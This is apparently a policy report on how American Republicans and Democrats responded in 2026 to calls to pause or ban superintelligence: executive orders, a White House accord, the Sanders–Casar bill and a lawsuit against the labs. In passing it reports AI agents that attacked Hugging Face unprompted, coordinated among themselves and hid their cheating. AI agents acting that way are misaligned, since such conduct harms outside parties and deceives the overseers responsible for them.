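In March 2026 the White House published the resulting framework, a few pages of recommendations. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, and to let existing agencies oversee AI in their own fields rather than create a new federal agency. It also asked Congress to protect children, creative workers, free speech and households' electricity bills. The framework offered something to most of the Republican groups that had opposed the earlier clause, but little to anyone worried about superintelligence, because it would remove state rules on frontier development. Congress had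 not enacted it by the start of December.

The promise to spare child protection measures also had limits. In February 2026 the White House opposed a Utah Republican legislator's bill that would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child safety. Supporters saw the bill as protecting children, but the White House saw it as another state's attempt to regulate developers.

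### The order of June 2026

By the spring of 2026, frontier models had become much better at finding weaknesses in software, and some officials wanted access to new models before their public release. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May that would have asked developers for 90 days of early access, but he called off the signing. Military Times' *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making* (2026) reported that Trump was concerned about falling behind competitors such as China. The cancellation reportedly followed calls from Sacks and other industry figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

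Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June, without a public ceremony. It shortened the requested early access from 90 days to about a month (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026), and participation was voluntary. Agencies had until 1 August to design the process. The order also directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). Those prosecutions rely on existing criminal law and target attackers, who may have nothing to do with the developer.

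Lawyers and journalists described the order as a larger change than its terms suggest. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls it the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI, which is true, but the administration had done very little before. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls it "a full circle", but Biden required developers to report test results, while Trump only invited them to share their models. Still, government experts may learn more from using a model for a month than from reading the developer's own report, so a company that took part could give the government more than Biden had demanded.

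Trump's hesitation in May suggests that industry allies can influence the administration's AI policy. Some of his officials wanted much more access to unreleased models than Trump requested in the final order, but these allies seem to have reached the president and got the request cut by two thirds.

### "HOAX", and an accord

Trump himself responded to the warnings after Amodei's essay of 12 September. In Ireland the next day, he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). In posts on Monday, he called AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In another post, he described opposition to AI and data centres as a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China.

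Trump also wrote that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and had stopped Amodei from doing bad things. This fits the June order. Someone can believe that criminals will misuse AI and that governments should punish them, without believing that AI might escape human control. The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for that view because nobody had told the agents to attack the company.

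The Defense Department added a cultural argument. It promised "Americanism, not effective altruism" in a graphic it posted, the Los Angeles Times reported. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them have worked on extinction risks from AI. The graphic made concern about those risks look like a rival group's ideology, which might make Republicans who shared the concern less willing to say so.

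Speaker Johnson took a softer line. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", according to Basu, but he wanted Trump to first call the heads of the AI companies to a meeting. He also told reporters, according to the AP, that legislatures tend to smother things in "red tape and hyper regulation". His caution mattered more than the opinions of most other Republicans because the Speaker largely decides which bills reach the House floor.

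The meeting took place at the White House on 29 September. Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page, along with Trump. They represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended and did not sign. Each signatory agreed to four layers of oversight:

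- controls that monitor what its models can do, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep them from hacking systems unintentionally;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but no court can enforce it. The companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company could test far less thoroughly than another and still comply. The accord does not require companies to publish test results or to delay a model that fails a test. A company that falsely told customers it was following the accord might face a deception case under American consumer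 law, but the penalty would be for the false statement, and a company could avoid it by openly leaving the accord.

In July 2023 seven companies made similar voluntary promises to Biden, including outside testing before release. The board committee is more specific than most of those promises, because directors who receive a written warning can't easily claim later that nobody told them. The signatories also accepted that legislators might eventually turn the measures into law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

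The first of the four layers also conflicts with what Trump had written two weeks earlier, because companies need controls against unintended hacking only if their models might do things nobody asked for. Such hacking would be far less serious than AI destroying humanity, but it is the same kind of failure.

### "Super Intelligence"

On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence". He had told the United Nations a week before that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order says the new name conveys "the true capabilities" of the technology. The order tells the executive branch not to acknowledge the old terms where it can legally avoid doing so, though agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations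 or contracts.

The new name makes a ban harder to discuss, whether or not Trump intended that. People who ask Congress to ban superintelligence mean a machine that no one has yet built, but listeners who have picked up the official usage may think they want to ban chatbots, translation software and the tools on a new government website. Republicans who favour a ban also face the problem that their own president uses the word as praise.

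At the signing Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (October 2026), "Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar". Clayton has experience of supervising large companies from chairing the financial markets regulator in Trump's first term, but that regulator has statutes to enforce. Congress has passed no law requiring developers to show Clayton their frontier models, so he would have to rely on the companies' consent or on laws written for other purposes.

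### Who objects, and to what

Republican critics of the fast-development policy want different things, and only a few want AI development to stop, though news stories often mention them together.

| Republican | Main complaint | What would change for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon | Companies are trying to build machines that surpass people | They could not build superintelligence until scientists and the public agreed |
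| Mike Rogers | Government cannot keep up | They would develop AI more slowly |
| Josh Hawley | Companies put workers, children and the public at risk | They would face federal tests and lawsuits, and could continue if they passed |
| Marsha Blackburn | AI products harm children and artists | Mostly rules for products, with some duties for developers |
| Ron DeSantis | Washington would take powers from the states | It would depend on the state |

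Bannon is the best-known Republican who wants a ban on superintelligence. He signed the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025, and on 15 September 2026 he told a conference in Washington that "this is a hinge in history" and that people had to "rise above it". The AP noted how much his views overlapped with those of Bernie Sanders. Bannon also fought preemption in 2025, but most of his allies in that fight had not called for any ban.

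Rogers, then the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, is a more surprising case because he was a Trump ally in a close race. Basu reported that Rogers said Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. He said this before the "HOAX" posts, but it already put him at odds with a president who wanted companies to build faster. He probably did not expect Michigan's voters to punish him for it.

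Hawley, the Missouri senator who questioned Altman in 2023, has the longest record among the party's objectors. In September 2026 he opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He told the AP that he wanted to protect working people, children and those "threatened by data centers", and that frontier models must not "blow up the internet and/or the world". Catastrophe, which he mentioned last, is one of several concerns. His bill with Blumenthal on testing advanced models would let development continue under supervision, and his proposal to bar companies from offering AI companions to children would not slow a frontier laboratory.

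DeSantis defends the states' power to regulate AI. In 2025 he complained that federal preemption would stop them from acting against online political censorship, predatory apps aimed at children, copyright violations and data centres that strain power and water supplies. He then proposed AI rules for Florida. A governor with these concerns could sue over a data centre in his own state and still accept the development of superintelligence in another.

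Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida's position is less clear. The Los Angeles Times reported that she was working with Sanders, the most prominent supporter of a ban, on legislation to contain AI's greatest dangers, but this doesn't show that she supports the ban itself.

Family-policy groups such as the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research organisation, joined the campaign against preemption mainly because they wanted states to be able to regulate chatbots and other products used by children. Religious conservatives are more likely to object to superintelligence itself. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders close to Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to him supporting powerful AI tools that cure diseases but opposing autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. This position is close to Tegmark's, and a Republican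 can adopt it without seeming hostile to technology.

A dozen or more Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they take the risks seriously, even though the president had called the gravest of those risks a hoax. That does not commit them to any particular bill. The AP reported that John Thune, who led the Senate's Republicans, wanted guardrails around the most consequential threats "without, in any way, harming our ability to stay ahead". John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted developers to be able to shut their systems down. Both senators accept that AI could be very dangerous but would let companies keep building it.

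In November a scandal involving Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, gave Republicans another reason to question the administration's China policy (described in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In December 2025, after Huang lobbied for it, the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *The New York Times* reported that American officials believed a woman close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump and Vance had pressed the board to take him back. Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, released licensing records showing that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. The scandal made it harder for the administration to tell Americans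 to accept fast development for the sake of beating China while it approved chips that would help Chinese developers catch up. But the usual Republican response was to demand tighter export controls, which Johnson also supported. Tighter controls are compatible with building as fast as possible at home, so the scandal damaged the administration's credibility on China more than the argument for racing.

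### Vance from Paris to Samford

Vance's tone has changed more than that of anyone else near the top of the administration. He had some doubts even in 2025, when his speeches were about opportunity. A few months after the Paris speech, he told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, that he had read a widely discussed forecast in which AI escapes human control. Asked whether the United States should pause if things looked dangerous, he said he did not know, and worried that if China did not pause too, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

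In May 2026, Vance told Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers in war, and said that humans had to make life-and-death decisions. He also endorsed Pope Leo XIV's warning against leaving the most important moral choices to machines, Military Times reported. In early September, he spoke of a dark spiritual energy around the AI industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Vance Sees 'Really Weird, Dark Spiritual Energy' Around AI*).

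His "Frankenstein" remarks later that month drew more attention. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, called them a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans could copy as they looked beyond Trump. Vance told the conservative host Steve Deace that he gets worried when companies announce that they have lost control of their tools, and that the answer is to hold them accountable, "not to give them regulatory protection and allow regulatory capture" (Blaze Media, *JD Vance to Steve Deace*, 2026).

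Both in Paris and in September 2026, Vance assumed that large companies ask for safety rules partly to protect themselves. He first concluded that governments should leave the industry alone, and later that somebody should make the companies pay for what goes wrong. Liability can make a developer more careful, but it applies after the damage is done, and no company could pay for the largest disasters that Amodei or Bannon fear.

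On 1 December, four weeks after his party's defeat in the midterms, Vance spoke at Samford University, a Christian university in Alabama. *Vance tells Republicans to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (Price, Chandler and Binkley, 2026) reports that he was considering a run for president in 2028. The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* quotes the passage on AI at length. He said superintelligence "will be just fine" on one condition, that "man must be in control of the robots". He was using "superintelligence" as Trump does, to mean AI in general. He told the students that God had given dominion over the earth to man, not to a machine.

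Vance wanted Congress to act on the danger of censorship. He said people worry about a robot taking their job in future but overlook the robot that is already trying to take away their free speech. Unless Congress passed protections, he said, the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship in American history. Semblen's digest of the coverage, *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, adds that he called the makers of nearly every powerful model "extremely secular" and "extremely progressive", with Musk as a possible exception. He also claimed that Anthropic's Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or sex. The coverage Semblen collected gave no further detail, so the story is poor evidence about the model.

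Vance had already promised in Paris that American AI would not become a tool for censorship, though The New Republic suggests that he first defended free speech in connection with AI at Samford. His call there for Congress to legislate was newer. Such a law could conflict with the First Amendment, which restrains the government and not private companies, and courts might find that telling a developer what its model must say violates the developer's rights.

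Vance has come to describe AI in much darker terms, but he supports few limits on how capable it becomes. His critics think that, as a candidate, he wants both the votes of people who fear AI and the support of people who build it. His remarks to Douthat are some evidence that his worry is sincere. But in both 2025 and 2026 he spoke as if companies, soldiers or Congress could keep control of AI while development continued, and he has not said what he would do if they lost it.

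## How did Democrats move towards a pause or a ban, and who resists?

Vance expects people to keep control of AI as companies continue to build it, but Bernie Sanders thinks the companies are already losing control. In September 2026 Sanders, who has twice run for president, became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios. Many Democrats have moved towards his position on data centres over the past year, but far fewer have done so on superintelligence.

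### From data centres to superintelligence

Sanders started with data centres. In late 2025 he was the first member of Congress to back a moratorium on building new ones, and most Democrats who were asked about the idea rejected it, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*. His bill, S. 4214, is dated 25 March 2026 (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York leads the effort in the House.

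The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a law ensuring "the safety and prosperity of the American people". That law would also have to expressly end the moratorium, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. AI companies can currently build while Congress is deadlocked. The moratorium would prevent this, giving them a reason to lobby for a safety law instead of against one.

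But the moratorium is a crude way to prevent superintelligence. A company could keep training stronger models in its existing data centres, while a hospital group that wanted ordinary AI services might have to wait for new capacity.

In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions the plan in passing. The bill addresses the complaint that a few shareholders will collect most of the gains from AI. It would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and if the fund kept AI shares, the public would profit from the race that Sanders now wants to end.

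The attack on Hugging Face led Sen. Bernie Sanders to make loss of control central to his argument. When he announced the ban on 3 September, his office quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another in July, including "We should obey collective". It also cited promises from three companies. Meta had said it would "stop development" if its technology went beyond what it could operate safely, OpenAI had said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's office claimed that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had temporarily paused some of its training in August, but no company had stopped developing frontier models.

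### What the bill would do

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It is reportedly numbered S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

The bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it keeps both of the sponsors' definitions: a system that beats people in most domains, and one able to destroy or disempower humanity. Under the second definition, a system very good at overthrowing governments would count even if it were mediocre at most other things. Ball's objection that nobody can measure these thresholds applies to both definitions.

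A less noticed part of the bill might affect companies sooner. Casar told reporters that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar added "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans" in a statement reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

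Some of this describes systems that already exist. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, which looks like deceiving humans, and Amodei says developers increasingly use AI to build better AI. A strict reading could therefore cover current frontier models. But the sponsors have been inconsistent about how to treat such abilities. Stan calls a system's power to change its own functions a warning sign to watch for. In their one-page summary, Sanders and Casar wrote that the new department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", which would let a company repair a model and keep it.

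The pause would begin immediately and apply to "advanced" systems, those trained with 10^25 or more operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used to train AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that many. GPT-4 was the best model when it came out in March 2023, three and a half years before the proposal. By the middle of 2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above that limit, and developers have released many since.

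About 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, would take roughly a month to perform 10^25 operations at ordinary efficiency. Any large AI company can cross that threshold several times a year, but a university department will not do so by accident.

The threshold makes the bill stricter than the 2023 pause letter, whose signatories asked laboratories not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4. A company that repeated GPT-4's training run would comply with the letter but break the bill's pause. In the European Union, a developer at the same threshold faces extra duties but can continue. Casar spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs and stressed that the bill would not pause all AI. That is accurate, since smaller models and specialised tools would mostly fall outside it. The summaries also describe a pause on development, which suggests that companies could keep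 selling models they had already trained, at least those without the forbidden abilities.

The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take longer than setting up the Department of Homeland Security, which took in most of its agencies about three months after George W. Bush signed the law creating it. Those agencies already had employees, offices and rules, while an AI department would have to hire people whom AI companies pay extremely well. The president would also have to nominate a secretary and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee, so either could prolong the pause by not acting. A president who disliked the pause might instead quickly fill the posts with people who would write weak rules.

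After the pause, the department would supervise development permanently. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter. It would have to submit its plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing the system to the public. A board of scientists would advise the department, whose staff would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built anyway. Most of this resembles the licensing agency that Lindsey Graham, a Republican, discussed with Altman in 2023. Sanders and Casar have added an initial pause and an upper limit that no licence can waive.

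Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, or forced dissolution in the case of a company, which the sponsors compare with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to their release, the penalties would apply to anyone who tried to get around "the pauses and prohibitions", so an engineer who trained a fairly ordinary model during the pause might face the same maximum sentence as one who built a superintelligence, though a judge could impose less. The comparison with nuclear weapons is much weaker for a model like GPT-4, which millions of people used without disaster.

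The bill would also make it American policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere. The new department would work with the State Department to seek international agreements, and the government would coordinate with allies and use export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory pause at home before any such agreement exists. Sanders responds that Ronald Reagan, an arch-conservative, negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist.

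The example shows that bitter rivals can reach a verifiable agreement. It offers less support for the sequence Sanders proposes, because Reagan kept deploying missiles until there was a treaty, whereas this bill would pause American development before negotiating. Sanders could reply that a country a few months ahead can pause briefly without falling behind, but he would then have to explain what would happen if the talks took years.

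### Who put their names to it

The sponsors' release lists no other cosponsors. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main group of left-wing Democrats in the House, but his sponsorship does not commit its members.

The supporters the sponsors did advertise work in the industry. The Los Angeles Times reported that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and objected to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who stressed that he spoke only for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the present course. These employees know the technology well and took some professional risk, but a few people who chose to speak out cannot show what most of their colleagues think.

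### Democrats who want something milder

Democrats had no agreed policy on AI when the ban was proposed. In August 2026, less than three months before the midterms, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* argued that they had offered only scattered proposals, mostly from the left, which the wider party had ignored. In May, Axios had asked Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts what Democrats would do differently if they won Congress, "even just something small". Markey said they would hold hearings. Barack Obama called in September for a public conversation about AI, and Hillary Clinton warned against partisan paralysis. Their statements put pressure on Democrats to produce a plan but did not call for a pause.

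House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had set up a commission on AI policy under Ted Lieu of California, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Lieu wanted a single federal standard. In Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (January 2026), he described his pitch to the White House and the industry as a choice between rules from 17 states and rules from Congress.

Lieu accepts part of what the companies want, since a federal standard would help them most if it replaced state laws. But he takes the extreme risks seriously, and he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. Someone can believe AI might kill everyone and still conclude that audits and federal standards are the most Congress will pass. Foushee emphasised sharing AI's benefits, as well as her work on civil rights and antitrust, which have little to do with superintelligence.

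Eleven advocacy groups wrote to Jeffries that the commission's leaders had deep ties to large technology companies. The groups wanted a clear break with Trump's deregulation. An anonymous House Democratic aide told Axios that merely condemning data centres was just as politically risky, because the party would look "as myopic and one-sided as Republicans are".

Sam Liccardo, who represents part of Silicon Valley, has made the fullest Democratic case against slowing down. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, a February 2026 opinion article from his House office, he wrote that "No amount of regulation will stop AI development" and that slowing innovation would let China write the rules for the next century. He was responding to the data-centre moratorium, seven months before the ban.

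Liccardo accepts that people are worried about jobs and electricity bills, but he says both problems predate ChatGPT. He would give tax credits to employers that train workers with universities, unions and high schools, and he notes that Ford is short of 5,000 well-paid mechanics. Because AI companies want speed more than money, he proposes that Congress offer faster permits to those that build their own power supplies or pay for grid improvements, so that households would not have to subsidise the new demand.

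He ends by asking Congress to steer, rather than brake or accelerate. But faster permits for data centres would accelerate AI, and would probably affect frontier development more than anything else in his plan. The bargain is a serious response to worries about electricity bills, and it might work better than a moratorium. His article never discusses superintelligence, and the bargain does not address worries about it.

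Ro Khanna, another Democrat from Silicon Valley, has gone further than most of his party towards a joint limit with China, but he has not endorsed the pause at home. He is the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, and during Xi Jinping's visit in September he called for an agreement between the two countries on "basic inspections and safety standards".

### The question most 2028 hopefuls avoided

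In late August, before Sanders announced his bill, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for president whether they agreed with him that AI executives should "stop building machines that humans cannot control." Only one answered the question directly, and none supported a halt. About half, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg, did not reply.

Agreeing with the question's wording would have committed candidates to little, since they could later have decided that no existing model was beyond human control. So they probably stayed silent more from fear of being associated with Sanders's position, or of offending somebody, than from considered opposition to a pause. Hardly any of them criticised him either.

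Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to a criticism when he asked, "A pause is fine — but then what?" One answer is in the bill that Sanders introduced a month later, under which a new department would use the time to write safety rules. But Emanuel seems to have been thinking of a pause on data centres, since he went on to talk about permits and the electricity grid.

Several others also answered a question about superintelligence with a policy on buildings, or were more forthcoming when Axios asked about buildings separately.

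| Possible candidate | On halting the technology | On data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Her chief of staff declined to comment | Leads the moratorium bill in the House |
| Ro Khanna | Did not directly address it; cited the pope's principles | Supports a pause in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin |
| Mark Kelly | No direct answer | None in communities that do not want them |
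| Cory Booker, Chris Van Hollen | No direct answer | Data centres should cover their own energy costs |
| Josh Shapiro, JB Pritzker | No direct answer | Both reversed earlier support; Pritzker revoked tax breaks |
| Chris Murphy | Sent an essay calling talk of ethical AI "whitewash" | No direct answer |

Ocasio-Cortez's silence is the most telling because she shares Sanders's politics and sponsors his moratorium, whose text quotes the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Her office would not say whether she agreed with him about the technology itself. Booker told the Senate in 2023 that there was no way to stop AI moving forward, and he has apparently not said otherwise since.

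Some of the presidential hopefuls became more active on AI in September. Newsom, who had vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risks two years earlier, signed an executive order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Both governors chose guardrails, but that doesn't show what they would do as president, because a governor cannot negotiate with China and a state that banned frontier development alone might only move it elsewhere.

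### What pushes and what holds back

Data centres gave Democrats an easy way into the subject, because a candidate can oppose them without asking voters to believe anything about future AI. Mikie Sherrill and Abigail Spanberger both attacked them in their winning 2025 campaigns for governor of New Jersey and Virginia. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, one of the groups that wrote to Jeffries, told Axios that "voters don't like subsidizing rich people." New York later passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centres, and Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor of Ohio, called for a conditional one.

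Climate concerns push the party the same way. A poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy institute found that 53 per cent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier, and Democrats accounted for much of the rise. Environmentalists have good reason to support the moratorium on data centres, but less reason to care whether the machines inside are superintelligent, and they might accept the machines if they ran on solar power. Trade unions have conflicting interests, because data centres create construction jobs while the software inside them may replace workers elsewhere.

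Anger at the owners of AI companies connects these complaints to the ban more directly. Many technology executives moved towards Trump in 2024, and six signed his accord in September 2026. Sanders and Casar call them oligarchs and argue that a handful of people should not decide the future of humanity. In December, after a Senate committee questioned Jensen Huang about his affair with a suspected Chinese spy, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts said that his conduct showed "exactly why he cannot be trusted" and why Congress had to pass laws, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The affair is a reason to worry about who controls chips, and it makes it harder to argue that companies can police themselves, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

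The same executives used to be useful to Democrats, and some in the party want their support again. Consultants and campaigners told Axios in January that some Democrats feared losing even more of Silicon Valley's support. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, a former technology investor, takes a gentler approach. The advertisement that launched his re-election campaign raised worries about AI and jobs but also promised that innovation could give everyone "a fair shot at the American dream". At an event in the spring he said Congress "desperately needs the AI community to come in and help us figure it out", and depending on the industry's advice will make it awkward for the party to threaten people in the industry with prison.

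Fear of China can persuade even Democrats who have no ties to the industry. Liccardo argues that America will lose influence if it slows down. Sanders agrees that the two countries must eventually act together, but thinks America can go first. His allies probably need to answer the China objection more than any other if they want votes from the centre of the party.

Some strategists thought the Democrats' caution was risky. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told Axios that Democrats were making "a big strategic error" by not claiming the issue, and imagined Vance becoming the first major presidential candidate after Ocasio-Cortez to support a moratorium on data centres. But most of the voter anger he had in mind was about data centres and utility bills, so championing it would not automatically earn Democrats trust on superintelligence.

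### Plans for January 2027

Sanders and Casar said in September that their bill should be a top priority if Democrats won both houses, Common Dreams reported. Democrats won both, but a month later most of the leading proposals were milder. In early December, the Associated Press found several bills and drafts in circulation, some of them bipartisan, and no clear agreement about which ideas would survive. The proposals differ in how much they concern superintelligence.

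| Proposal | Connection with superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Federal safety standards for AI systems | Depends on whether the standards cover loss of control |
| Continuous independent evaluation of frontier models | Could reveal dangerous abilities early, but would not by itself forbid building them |
| Mandatory incident reports | Would tell officials about failures like July's after they happened |
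| Transparency rules for high-risk models | Slight, unless companies had to disclose how they build more capable models |
| A "kill switch" that lets a company stop its system | Aimed at loss of control, though a superintelligence might get round it |
| The Sanders–Casar bill | Would forbid it |

Democrats also have to decide whether federal rules should override state ones. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that they look for common ground with the White House's March framework, but warned that doing so while convincing constituents that a law met all their concerns would be hard. It would be even harder to convince people worried about superintelligence, because the framework would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. A deal built on it could leave frontier developers with fewer rules than before.

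Senators had not settled whether to create a new committee on AI either. A select committee, which Congress sets up for a single subject, could build expertise and keep the large risks from getting lost among bills on chatbots and copyright. But existing committee chairs would have to share power with it, and many select committees can investigate but cannot send bills to the floor. A new panel might therefore hold more of the hearings Markey promised.

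In the first week of December, Sanders told the Senate that AI development should be treated as a national emergency. He called it "insane" to keep building a technology that many of the most knowledgeable people in the world say "we cannot control". Bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so he and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs and look for cosponsors. It would then need 60 votes to advance in the Senate.

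After that it would need Trump's signature. He promised the United Nations in September to encourage AI, "not rein it in", and a pause on advanced models is plainly the sort of restraint he meant. If he vetoed the bill, supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him, assuming every member voted. Democrats have a better chance with narrower rules, which they could attach to a defence or spending bill that Trump would be reluctant to reject, as Republicans tried to do with preemption in 2025. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". Such a deal could include audits, but a company that passed them could keep trying to build superintelligence.

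## How do companies, unions, churches and campaigners frame the question?

On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups asked a Californian court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one each already has, according to Athrappully (2026) in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. Congress is unlikely to pass such a ban soon.

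The groups agreed on that remedy for different reasons, which they gave in a joint press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety, cited chatbots that "push kids toward suicide". The Alliance for Secure AI objected that companies were handing AI research to AI. Public Citizen, a consumer group, accused executives of taking risks that the public would bear. Irreplaceable Education Fund talked about jobs, schools, household bills and "billionaire Big Tech CEOs".

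California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court halt a business practice that breaks another law. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computers. They also cite a state law that stops a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI acted alone. But a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must show that it has already lost money or property, and a risk of future extinction does not meet that requirement. A judge may also be reluctant to freeze an industry at the request of four non-profits. Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies' own warnings, which Swenson (2026) calls "alarming acknowledgments" in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

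### Companies and investors

Anthropic says the problem is speed. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it endorsed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter by AI company employees, and said the world needs "tools to deliberately pace the frontier". The letter's signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, according to a passage quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. Signing it therefore doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. Anthropic blames competition more than any particular rival, and a slowdown that bound everyone would keep it from falling behind.

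Anthropic also has new shareholders to satisfy, having sold shares to the public in November. Two days before the lawsuit, it told the financial markets regulator that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Shareholders can sue a company for hiding a danger, so it has a legal reason to put such warnings in a regulatory filing, though critics often dismiss them as marketing. Lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so the filing is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.

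Mark Zuckerberg worries about who will control AI. In August he rejected the idea that the only safe path is "an extreme concentration of power", and said that individuals should direct AI towards their own goals. His company, Meta, has a commercial interest in this argument, because it has billions of users and has often published models for others to build on. Campaigners for a ban also complain about concentrated power, though they usually mean companies like Meta.

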